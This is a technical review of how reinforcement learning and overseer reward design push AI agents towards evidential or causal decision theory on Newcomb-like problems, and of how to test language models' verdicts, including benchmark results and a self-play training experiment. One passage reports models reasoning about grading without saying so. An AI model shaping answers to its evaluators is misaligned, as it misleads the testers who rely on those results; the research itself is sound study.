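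*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) analyses a learner that repeatedly finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it and lets the environment change. The paper proves that this process converges to a stable policy when a regularization term is added to the objective, under assumptions about how the environment responds. Similar results hold for a learner that takes only gradient steps and for one that sees only a finite number of runs. These results guarantee stability, and in Newcomb's problem with a policy-sampling predictor the stable policy is to two-box.

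### Does training favour EDT or CDT?

Finnveden (2019), in the discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard*, says that model-free reinforcement learning learns the EDT policy in most or all situations. A model-free agent learns which acts earn reward without modelling its environment. Finnveden was replying to Vanessa Kosoy, who had argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because one-boxing earns more money.

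Kosoy still sees a resemblance to CDT, because an agent that learns by trial and error treats its acts as uncaused and learns what follows from them. But it learns this from correlations, so it comes to regard one-boxing as the cause of the money in the box. On this view, the agent one-boxes by causal reasoning from a physically incorrect model.

Both positions are consistent with a predictor whose prediction matches the agent's act. Later in the exchange, Kosoy notes that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. She thinks a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about, because the agent can hardly discover this from experience. Bell and colleagues' theorem covers this second kind of predictor, for which Finnveden's claim holds only in the sense that an EDT agent that knows its own probabilities also two-boxes.

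Kosoy also distinguishes predictors that learn from the agent's past choices from those that only analyse its source code. She expects agents to one-box against the first kind and two-box against the second. Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 this round but fills the box in the next. An agent that remembers its last choice and plans ahead will one-box if a dollar in the next round is worth more to it than a tenth of a cent now. CDT also recommends one-boxing in this case, because the act causes the next box to be full.

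For repeated XOR blackmail, Kosoy proposes an agent that learns partial models of the world and relies on what each one guarantees. One such model specifies only that termites come 1% of the time, whatever the letters and payments. Under this model, refusing to pay guarantees the agent an average of at least −$10,000 a round. In another model, termites never come if the agent pays after a letter. This model also fits everything the agent will observe with a perfect predictor, but it doesn't specify whether a letter will come, so it guarantees nothing better than −$1,000,000. The agent therefore acts on the first model and refuses to pay.

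She thinks this method fails in counterfactual mugging, because the agent cannot learn from observation that Omega's payments depend on what the agent would have done after tails. That is true of an agent that never changes its policy, since it has no results from another policy to compare. But if the agent paid for a thousand rounds and then refused for a thousand, and Omega responded to the agent's current policy, the agent would see the $10,000 payments stop.

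In a 2026 blog post, Redwood Research argued that ordinary reinforcement learning encourages CDT, at least in AIs that seek reward. People disagree about whether training could produce such AIs. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, some expect powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake, while others think reward merely shapes a mixture of context-dependent habits.

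A commenter on the Redwood Research post restates its argument about training in terms of randomness. Once the policy is fixed, the agent's act is a random draw, and nothing in the environment depends on that draw before it happens. Any relation between the act and the return must then come from the act's effects, so training rewards acts only for their effects, which is also how CDT evaluates them. The same reasoning explains the −K in Newcomb's problem, and it applies to most language-model training, where separate copies make separate draws.

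The commenter objects that this describes the usual training setup and shows no fundamental connection with CDT. If a trainer fixed the randomness so that two copies always made the same choice, cooperating would give a reward of 1 and defecting a reward of 0, and the copies would learn to cooperate. The commenter concedes that nobody trains models this way. The example is another form of the act-matching predictor. It supports the objection because it changes only the source of randomness and keeps the same learning algorithm.

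A baseline is an amount, often an average return, that the trainer subtracts from each return before updating the policy. The same commenter suggests that without a baseline, training would encourage cooperation if the agent played many prisoner's dilemmas in which the twin followed the agent's policy more or less closely, because agents that cooperate would end up in games with higher returns. If the twin makes its own draws, omitting the baseline does not have this effect on average. In each game, the part of the return that is common to both acts pushes p up as much as down, so the slope is −1 with or without a baseline.

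But the choice of baseline does matter in transparent Newcomb when the predictor foresees the draw. Suppose the agent one-boxes half the time when it sees a full box and always two-boxes when it sees an empty one, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

| Baseline | Amount subtracted | Average slope of the update | What the agent learns on a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | $500,505 | About +489,000 | One-box |
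| Average over runs with a full box | $1,000,010 | About −20 | Two-box |

When the agent would have two-boxed on seeing a full box, it usually finds the box empty. Those runs count against two-boxing only if the baseline is the average over all runs, because a baseline taken from full-box runs leaves them out. But using the average over all runs does not always lead to the *ex ante* optimal policy. In XOR blackmail with the same kind of predictor, an agent trained with that baseline learns to pay.

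The commenter's last objection, about behaviour outside training, is that an AI that understands its situation might use FDT to get the most reward, reasoning that its acts carry no evidence about the environment in training but will in deployment. This could work if training contained no copies or predictors. But in games against copies that each draw their own action, an agent that followed FDT and cooperated would score below those that defected, and the updates would push it towards defection.

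Reinforcement learning updates act on behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that rival accounts of what AIs will want share a justification, because each proposed motivation leads to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Similarly, in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that samples its action independently, a CDT agent defects, and so does an EDT agent that knows its own action probabilities. Training would reinforce both equally, but against a copy that shares their random seed, the EDT agent would cooperate and the CDT agent would defect.

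## How to train for one verdict and not the other

Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead to one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whether the predictor foresees the agent's random draws. A designer who wants a particular verdict, whatever the predictor is like, has to change something about the training, and the reward is the easiest thing to change.

### Who computes the reward

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer, which can be a person or a program, plays the part of the reward function in reinforcement learning. It scores each act by estimating how well things have turned out by the designer's standards. The system therefore contains two decision theories, one in how the overseer calculates the score and one in how the agent maximizes it.

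In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, suppose first that the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has made. The overseer then uses that amount as the score. Its formula makes no difference, because it already knows the payoff and learns nothing more about it from the act. The choice therefore depends on the agent's own decision theory. An EDT agent expects 900,000 from one-boxing and 101,000 from two-boxing, while a CDT agent expects 1,000 more from two-boxing.

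Now suppose the money goes, unobserved, to something the designer values, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If the overseer scores the agent by the expected payoff conditional on its act, it awards 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing. Even a CDT agent then one-boxes, because its act causes the score. If the overseer instead uses the causal expectation and thinks the opaque box is full with probability one half, it awards 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, and even an EDT agent two-boxes.

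| What the overseer sees | Overseer's formula | EDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | Either | One-box | Two-box |
| Only the act | E[R \| a] | One-box | One-box |
| Only the act | E[R \| do(a)] | Two-box | Two-box |

Oesterheld proves that this pattern holds in general for these two kinds of overseer. He also notes that the last row is odd from a causal decision theorist's point of view. A causal decision theorist agrees that an agent that has two-boxed has probably made only $1,000, so the accurate score is the one that conditions on the act. To teach two-boxing, the overseer has to award scores that it knows are poor estimates.

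Many real overseers would see some of both the act and its results. Suppose the overseer sees the payoff in a random share s of runs, and in the rest scores the act by its expected payoff conditional on that act. A CDT agent that cannot tell which kind of run it is in one-boxes when (1 − s) × 799,000 exceeds s × 1,000, so it two-boxes only if the overseer sees the payoff in more than 99.875% of runs.

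Scoring the act alone can also solve the problem with policy-sampling predictors. If one-boxing scores 900,000 however often the agent does it, both value-based learning and an ordinary policy gradient lead to one-boxing. This works only if the overseer ignores what it knows about the agent's probabilities. Otherwise, two-boxing would score 1,000 more than one-boxing, as it does for an EDT agent that knows its own p.

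The overseer can avoid this by scoring each act as though it were the agent's whole policy. Oesterheld allows the "act" in his model to be the choice of a policy, so the overseer can teach the *ex ante* optimal policy. Its scores are then the values of J, so it would favour refusing the blackmailer and leaving the thousand behind when the agent sees a full box.

The weakness of this method is that payoffs don't correct the overseer's formula. An overseer that wrongly believes the predictor is 90% accurate will teach one-boxing even if the predictor guesses at random, and the agent will give up $1,000 each time. If designers want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices, Oesterheld advises having the overseer assign rewards before it observes anything new about the world. He warns that this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer looks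 at both the act and the world, designers need to align both the overseer's decision theory and the agent's. His proofs cover a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, so they don't show how an agent would acquire one.

### Learning from other agents' records

A designer can also fit a statistical model to records of what other agents did and what returns they received, then build an agent that takes the act with the highest predicted return. Such an agent uses the EDT formula, but its probabilities describe the agents in the records. This is why the learner in the smoking example abstained even though abstaining did not improve its health.

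The same thing can happen without a gene. Suppose two equally common diseases look alike until a doctor runs a test. Drug A cures one and drug B cures the other. A cure is worth 10, the wrong drug is worth 0, and a third treatment is worth 7 for either disease. Expert doctors run the test and usually prescribe the matching drug, and never the wrong one. In their records both drugs average 10 and the third treatment averages 7. An agent that relies on these averages without seeing the test result will prescribe A or B, and will average only 5.

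This is a shift in distribution, meaning that the data the model learned from differ systematically from the cases where the agent uses it. Let X be the disease, A the treatment and U the value of the result. The fitted model weights the diseases by P(X | A), which reflects the experts' knowledge. The new agent chooses without that knowledge, so the right calculation is

P(X, U | A) = P(X) · P(U | A, X)

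With these probabilities, each drug scores 5 and the third treatment scores 7. Applying CDT to the experts' data, by setting the treatment from outside, gives the same scores. EDT and CDT therefore agree once the EDT agent uses probabilities that apply to itself. However, the correction requires the value of the wrong drug, and the experts' records contain no cases where the wrong drug was given, so the designer has to get that value from an experiment or from medical knowledge.

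A similar shift occurs when a language model continues its own text. A model trained on human writing learns to predict the next word from earlier words that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it wrote the earlier words itself. If it has produced a few phrases that only a confident expert would use, it may continue as the expert would, although it lacks the expert's knowledge. This may explain some false statements by language models, but there is little evidence for it. One remedy is to let the model write the opening, ask a person for the next word, and train the model to predict that word. The update must apply only to the prediction and not to how the model writes the opening, or the model will also learn to write openings that are easy to continue.

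In Newcomb's problem, cutting the link between the act and the hidden state can be a mistake. Suppose the records come from human players and a predictor that was right about 90% of them, so one-boxers averaged $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. If the predictor is as accurate about the new program as it was about people, these averages apply to the program, and cutting the link would lead it to two-box and earn $799,000 less on average. If the predictor can predict only people and leaves the opaque box empty for every program, one-boxing earns nothing. The records are identical in both cases, so the designer must find out separately how the predictor will treat the program.

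An agent that always takes the act with the highest predicted return can also fail to correct a wrong prediction. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its model wrongly predicts that taking the $10 bill will bring nothing. It takes the $5 bill every time, so it never observes anything that contradicts the prediction. The usual fix is to have the agent choose acts at random while collecting data. But a policy-sampling predictor does not predict those random choices, so in Newcomb's problem the resulting data favour two-boxing.

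### Adding the environment's response to the gradient

The direct remedy for a policy-gradient update that omits the predictor's response is to put the missing term back. If r(a, π) is the average return from act a in the environment that policy π produces, the full gradient for a single decision is

∇J = Σ_a r(a, π) ∇π(a) + Σ_a π(a) ∇r(a, π)

In Newcomb's problem with a policy-sampling predictor, the first sum is the −K of the ordinary update and the second is the missing M.

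Mandal and colleagues left a gradient method of this kind as an open problem for performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives one for problems with many steps. Its gradient adds two terms to the ordinary one. The first covers the policy's effect on rewards, and the second covers its effect on the probabilities of moving between states, weighted by how those moves affect later returns.

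Their introductory example is a bank that approves loans by credit score. Its approval rate changes the finances of the population and therefore the scores of later applicants. If the bank optimizes for today's applicants, it chooses a different threshold and earns a different average return than if it accounts for this change.

Basu and colleagues also split any policy's shortfall into two parts: what the agent would gain by switching to the best policy if the environment stayed the same, and what it would gain from the environment's response to the switch. For an agent that always two-boxes, the first part is −$1,000 and the second is $1,000,000. Methods that retrain the agent on its current environment account for only the first part, so they don't move the agent away from two-boxing.

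In their experiments, the new method earned much higher average returns than two existing methods that aim for stable policies. The theoretical guarantee is weaker. For one class of policies and environments, they prove that the method comes within about 1/(1 − γ) of the best return, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later, and further training does not shrink this margin. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted return is also at most 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee alone rules out few policies.

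To use this gradient directly, the designer has to know or estimate how rewards and transitions change with the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) avoids this requirement by comparing the returns of nearby policies. In Newcomb's problem with an accurate policy-sampling predictor, p = 0.51 returns $510,490 and p = 0.49 returns $490,510. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives the full slope, M − K = $999,000.

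To compare the two policies, the agent must deploy both and let the predictor respond to each. When p is close to one half, the return of a single run has a standard deviation of about $500,000, so the agent needs about 5,000 runs of each policy before the difference in average return is twice its standard error.

Even the full gradient can lead to the wrong policy. Against the predictor that forecasts the more common choice in a thousand runs, the box is almost certainly empty at both p = 0.3 and p = 0.31. The true slope of J is therefore −K, and following it leads to two-boxing, although an agent with p = 0.6 would do far better.

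Chen and Huang rule out such traps by adding a regularizer, a bonus for choosing randomly. They prove that if the bonus is strong enough relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy, any policy that no small change appears to improve is the best policy for the combined objective. The proof also requires that the environment respond smoothly and that the agent visit every state often enough. If transitions respond too strongly to the policy, the condition on the bonus may fail however strong the bonus is. In the example with a thousand runs, a bonus of a few thousand dollars is enough. It draws p toward one half, where the predictor's forecast begins to change, and the agent settles slightly above one half with the box nearly always full.

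When these methods work, they find the *ex ante* optimal policy, whether or not the predictor foresees the agent's draws.

### Learners that maximize a guarantee

The methods so far need either a correct formula or many trials of different policies. As another option, Kosoy proposes, in the discussion under Finnveden's post, an agent that relies on the returns that partial models of the world guarantee. A policy's guaranteed return under a partial model is its average return in the worst case the model allows.

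In each round of repeated XOR blackmail, the letter may arrive. If it does, the agent either pays or refuses. In either case, the agent then finds out whether it has termites. The table shows the guarantees from Kosoy's two models, with a 1% chance of termites.

| Partial model | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Termites come 1% of the time, whatever the letters and payments | −$11,000 | −$10,000 |
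| Termites never come if the agent pays after a letter | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In the first row, a payer does worst when a letter arrives every round, which adds $1,000 to the average termite damage of $10,000. If the agent's prior includes this model in a form it can learn, its average return will eventually be at least −$10,000 a round. It can reach that average only by refusing to pay, since every payment adds to the loss.

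The second model does not affect what the agent does. In its worst case no letter comes, the agent has no chance to pay, and termites destroy the house, so any behaviour meets its guarantee.

If we fill the gap in the second model by correctly specifying that a payer gets letters in 99% of rounds and has termites in the rest, paying guarantees −$10,990, which is still worse than refusing. A model in which the letter comes every round and a payer never has termites would guarantee −$1,000, but the first round without a letter refutes it.

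The researcher Abram Demski agreed with Kosoy that one cannot separate decision theory from learning, but doubted that the method would work with a predictor much slower than the agent. If the agent settled on two-boxing, a model in which one-boxing fills the box would make one-boxing look attractive. If it settled on one-boxing, a model in which its choice has no effect on the box would make two-boxing look attractive. The agent might therefore settle on two-boxing or never settle on either choice.

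Kosoy eventually offered a construction for this case. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor to copy. The agent can then learn a partial model in which the predictor cooperates as long as the agent cooperates and runs no such program. That model guarantees the return from mutual cooperation, so the agent has a reason to remain predictable.

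They also disagreed about agents that care little about the future. If encounters with the predictor are far apart, such an agent can value the extra $1,000 now more than the million in the next round. Demski objected that it would two-box while wishing it had been the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy answered that two-boxing is correct by the agent's own priorities, and that an agent starting from ignorance must care about the distant future or it has no time to learn. Even a patient agent may know that an encounter is its last. Demski pointed out that future rounds then give it no reason to one-box, and that the incentive can also disappear from many earlier rounds, working backward from the last.

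The method fails in counterfactual mugging because Kosoy's models predict observations only from the history, which does not include what the agent would have done on tails. She suggested letting the agent commit before the toss. The commitment is then an ordinary act, so the agent can observe that Omega pays after heads if and only if the agent has committed to paying.

Demski worried that an agent with this power would bind itself foolishly before it knew enough, and suffer for it forever. Kosoy replied that commitments should expire, perhaps after a time that the agent chooses. Demski accepted that this would usually work but saw no principled way to set the time. An agent that commits too late loses the benefit and may choose badly if it commits too soon. Kosoy was not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging.

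In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues implemented a version of this approach in software. The underlying theory, infra-Bayesianism, represents uncertainty by a set of evaluators. Each evaluator gives a policy an expected value, and the policy's score is the lowest of these values. After an observation, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops the possibilities it has ruled out, but the infra-Bayesian rule carries their value forward as a constant to help keep later choices consistent with the *ex ante* evaluation.

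The program's switch to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55 in Newcomb's problem follows from how the predictor works. With accuracy α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so with prizes of 10 and 1

J(p) = 10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

The slope is 20α − 11, which is zero at α = 0.55. At that accuracy every policy returns 5.5.

This test does not use most of the theory. The program had no uncertainty that required considering a worst case, and with a single evaluator, the lowest value is the ordinary expected value, here J. The agent also saw nothing informative before choosing, so the special updating rule had no effect.

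A separate experiment without a predictor shows that caution can reduce returns. The agent chose between two slot machines, and in risky worlds the machine that paid more often could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median shortfall of 9.6 from the best policy, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct assumption.

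### Agents that predict themselves

Designers who want EDT's verdicts can give the agent a world model that conditions on the agent's own acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) describes agents that learn to predict their own acts and their environment together. Each hypothesis, called a universe, specifies both the agent's policy and the behaviour of everything else. The agent updates its belief in each universe after every observation and every act of its own. It then chooses the act with the highest expected return under the updated model.

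Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, the agent here can learn about other agents from its own choice of act, because some universes contain agents that decide in similar ways. The paper uses action-evidential decision theory partly because it allows cooperation between similar agents, and partly because present-day foundation models already estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. It sets aside the policy-evidential form and functional decision theory because they are hard to formalize for long sequences of decisions.

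The main theorems concern games that the same agents play forever, each seeing all past moves and knowing its own payoffs. Each agent's prior must give some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself, and a positive probability to every possible history. Under these conditions, the agents' predictions become accurate and their behaviour approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs are nearly right about what actually happens. If all the agents also have the same model, their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which they evaluate deviations using a shared account of how their policies depend on one another.

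A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this can produce cooperation. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The players are two identical agents that care only about the current round and do not know they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior.

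Let m be the prior probability that an unrelated policy would have defected in every round so far. Cooperating becomes the better choice when α exceeds m/(1 + m), which is when the agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose α is 10% and m after k rounds is 5% + 95%/2^k. Both agents defect for four rounds. By then, their matching moves have made each think the other is probably a copy, so they cooperate from then on. If α were 4%, they would defect forever, because m never falls below 5%.

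The paper argues for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since describing two copies of one program takes about half as much information as describing two unrelated programs. It proves that, under a universal prior that favours simple universes, an agent's policy is always some evidence about its environment. The proof does not show that this evidence is strong enough for cooperation in a given game.

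The example also depends on explaining the agents' behaviour by deterministic policies. Suppose instead that each agent believes both players cooperate independently with the same unknown probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Cooperating then raises the probability that the other player cooperates by one third, the same increase as this belief gives in Newcomb's problem. In this game the increase would have to exceed one half to justify cooperating, so the agents would defect from the first round.

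These agents condition on everything they have observed, so a designer who wants them to one-box when the box is opaque also gets EDT's less profitable choices, which are to two-box when the boxes are transparent and to pay in XOR blackmail.

The guarantee is much weaker outside repeated games with known payoffs. The paper proves that in any environment, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent that believes any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic never changes it, and so never finds out that the belief is false. The paper concludes that such agents need robust exploration, and leaves adapting existing methods to later work.

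In that setting, an agent that does not model itself can also cooperate if it gives enough weight to an environment in which its own move causes the other player to make the same move. With suitable priors, it eventually cooperates under the same condition on α as the self-predicting agent. But it does so because it wrongly believes that its move controls its opponent, whereas the self-predicting agent treats its move as evidence about a copy.

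## Testing which verdict a trained model follows

We can rarely tell which standard a model follows from how a developer trained it. The standard depends largely on which predictors the model encountered in training and on how its training text discussed decision theory. A tester can learn more by giving the model problems on which the standards disagree. EDT, CDT and the *ex ante* optimal policy each give a different set of answers to Newcomb's problem, transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail, so these three problems make a good first test.

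### Writing the questions

The tester has to state what the predictor knows, because EDT's answers depend on it. The table gives those answers for a reliable but fallible predictor. In every row, the *ex ante* optimal answers are to one-box, one-box and refuse.

| What the model knows about the predictor | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, full box | XOR blackmail, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
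| It foresees the act without running a copy | One-box | Two-box | Pay |
| It draws its own sample, and the model knows its own probabilities | Two-box | Two-box | Refuse |
| It runs a copy that sees what the model sees | One-box | One-box | Refuse with halfing, pay with thirding |

The last row is a problem when testing language models, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on any prompt. A model that one-boxes after seeing a full box may be following the *ex ante* optimal policy, or it may be following EDT and suspect that it is the predictor's copy. One remedy is to write the prompt about a person whose brain the predictor has scanned, and to state that the predictor never creates anyone who sees what she sees. The tester then learns what the model recommends to the person, which may differ from what the model would do itself.

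Before asking for a choice, the tester should check that the model can correctly state the payoff in each case, the probability of a full box given each act, and the acts that EDT and CDT recommend. If it gets these wrong, its choice is only weak evidence of which theory's verdict it follows.

Changing the prizes shows whether a model calculates or repeats a familiar answer. In early 2026 a forum user put Newcomb's problem to seven leading models, all of which chose one box, and then asked whether they would still do so if the large prize were $1,001, one dollar more than the small prize. One-boxing then has the higher score, under both EDT and J, only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. Grok 4 calculated that, with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing would average about $990 and two-boxing about $1,010, but it still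 took one box. The forum user thought this answer more principled than DeepSeek's, but neither EDT nor J supports it at that accuracy. The survey was informal, and one conversation with each model is not enough to establish how it usually answers.

A tester can distinguish EDT from the *ex ante* standard, even when the box is opaque, by showing the model a record of its own past choices. Against a policy-sampling predictor, an EDT agent that starts with a uniform belief about its probability of one-boxing switches to two-boxing once it has seen 998 of its choices, although the best policy is still to one-box. The tester could show the model 2,000 of its earlier choices in the same problem. A model that one-boxes without the record and two-boxes with it behaves as EDT requires.

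The tester should also distinguish what a model does for reward from what it calls rational. A model might defect whenever points are at stake because training rewarded defection, yet still argue in an essay that cooperation is rational. Each problem therefore needs two versions, one in which the model earns points for its choice and one in which it only says which choice is rational.

Both versions are subject to outside pressure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one language model, the model reasons about grading at significant rates, sometimes without putting this into words. Questions about rationality can also lead a model to defer to experts. A user who tried several wordings of Newcomb's problem found that Fable 5 took two boxes by default, but one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

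### What models say about decision theory

The largest set of ready-made questions is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 have no correct answers and concern attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing.

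*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Cooper checked them all independently, so they expect a perfect model to score at or very near 100%. If a model scores as high as Claude Fable 5 did, its choice in Newcomb's problem is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the theories.

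On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to give more of the answers EDT recommends. The benchmark's makers found a correlation of about 0.8 between capability and these answers across all the models they tested. The correlation was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. They say Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.

It is unclear why more capable models more often give answers that agree with EDT. Perhaps all models lean towards EDT equally, and capable ones are better at working out which answer it gives. The makers tested this by comparing models that did equally well on the capability questions about a given scenario. General capability still predicted the models' attitudes to that scenario, which counts against this explanation. Readers suggested that the cause might be training text from LessWrong, an internet forum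 where one-boxing is popular, or companies training their models on Claude's output. Among Anthropic's main models, release date predicts attitudes just as well as capability does, so any steady change in Anthropic's training would also fit the data.

A high EDT score on DTBench does not show that a model follows EDT rather than the *ex ante* optimal policy. In the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, the DTBench team counted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, excluding questions that also measure other things. EDT, updateless EDT and functional decision theory (FDT) all give the same answer on 13 of the 17, and ordinary EDT differs from the other two theories on only two.

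Some attitude questions also measure something other than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will learn to behave more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give the same answer.

When asked directly, leading models tend to say they prefer FDT. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named it as their favourite theory in all 100 samples, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT. FDT gives the *ex ante* optimal answer in all three test problems. If these models act on their stated view, they will leave the $1,000 behind when they see a full box and refuse to pay the blackmailer.

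Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of FDT's inventors, suggests looking for a model that one-boxes, as EDT recommends, and smokes in the smoking gene problem, as CDT recommends. In the survey of early 2026, six of the seven models gave both answers, and the seventh declined to say whether it would smoke. This pattern rules out CDT and the simplest form of EDT, but an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence also one-boxes and smokes. A tester needs transparent Newcomb or XOR blackmail to distinguish that form of EDT from FDT.

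All seven models also gave the thirder's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, so under EDT they should pay even a blackmailer that always simulates them first. Asking a model about its self-locating beliefs is therefore useful whenever a test problem involves a simulation.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two.

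| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

If the other player is a copy that makes its own random draw, this is Newcomb's problem with a policy-sampling predictor. Cooperating corresponds to one-boxing, with a large prize of 2 and a small one of 1. When both copies cooperate with probability p, the average return is

J(p) = p² · 1 + p(1 − p) · (−1) + (1 − p)p · 2 = p

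The best policy is therefore always to cooperate, although at any fixed p defecting returns 2p and cooperating only 2p − 1.

Under EDT, cooperating is better only if it raises the probability that the copy cooperates by more than one half. With a uniform belief about p, cooperating doesn't raise that probability enough. But an agent should cooperate if it is sure that it always makes the same choice and doesn't know which choice that is. Defection in this game is therefore weak evidence that a model follows CDT.

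Models often face opponents that resemble them without being exact copies. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt left similarity out, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

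Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, and less often at higher scores, falling to 0%. Each rate comes from only ten samples, so a rate near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

To explain these choices, Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning each model wrote before answering. Self-interest was an important consideration for every model at every similarity score. The argument that players who reason alike will choose alike became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Models that cooperated seem to have done so largely because they expected to earn more, as an EDT agent would.

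Other results fit this account less well, and part of the effect may come from the word "similarity" itself. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the score measured difference instead of similarity. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that represented only random noise. An agent weighing the evidence would ignore such scores if it knew how they were produced.

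Kundu and colleagues also formalize partial similarity. A player considering a change of strategy expects the other player to make the same change with probability b, and otherwise not to change. With the payoffs in the table, a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects a payoff of 2(1 − b) instead of 1, and one who leaves mutual defection expects 2b − 1 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when b is at least one half, and mutual defection is stable when b is at most one half.

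At b = 0 this gives the usual Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. At b = 1 it selects the shared policy with the highest J. For values in between, a two-player equilibrium falls short of the best shared policy by at most (1 − b) times the range of payoffs. At 95% similarity (b = 0.95) and a payoff range of 3 points, the shortfall is at most 0.15 points.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

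In August 2026 researchers tested whether playing such games in training would change a model's views on decision theory. They trained Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that cooperate at high similarity, on 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model. In one, two stallholders set their prices. In another, two copies each wrote a haiku, and the payoff depended on whether the poems mentioned a river. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

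At each of 70 steps, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times, for 35,840 answers in all. The researchers scored each answer against the other 15 to the same prompt and reinforced those with above-average scores.

Because defecting always scores more and J(p) = p, training pushes the average return from its maximum of 1 towards 0. The researchers trained the model until its behaviour stopped changing, by which time it had shifted to defecting. In a sample from the first step, the model reasons that an identical model will make the same choice, and cooperates. In a sample from the last step, it answers the same prompt by treating defection as dominant.

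Half of the prompts gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. For those,

J(p) = 9p − 8p²

which is highest at p = 9/16, where it equals about 2.53. Always cooperating returns only 1. Some defection therefore improves the average on these prompts, but defecting still scores 8p + 1 more than cooperating at every p, so the updates push the model past the best mix and on towards a return of 0.

Training also made Kimi favor CDT more often. Across 1,000 samples, it named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, Kimi switched from EDT to CDT on 24 and from CDT to EDT on 2. Only 3 of the 24 involved a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the shift was not simply a failure to understand the theories.

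The effect of training depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, it answered yes in none of 20 samples before or after training. Its written reasoning suggests that, while answering, it came to agree with the forum's users that cooperation is rational.

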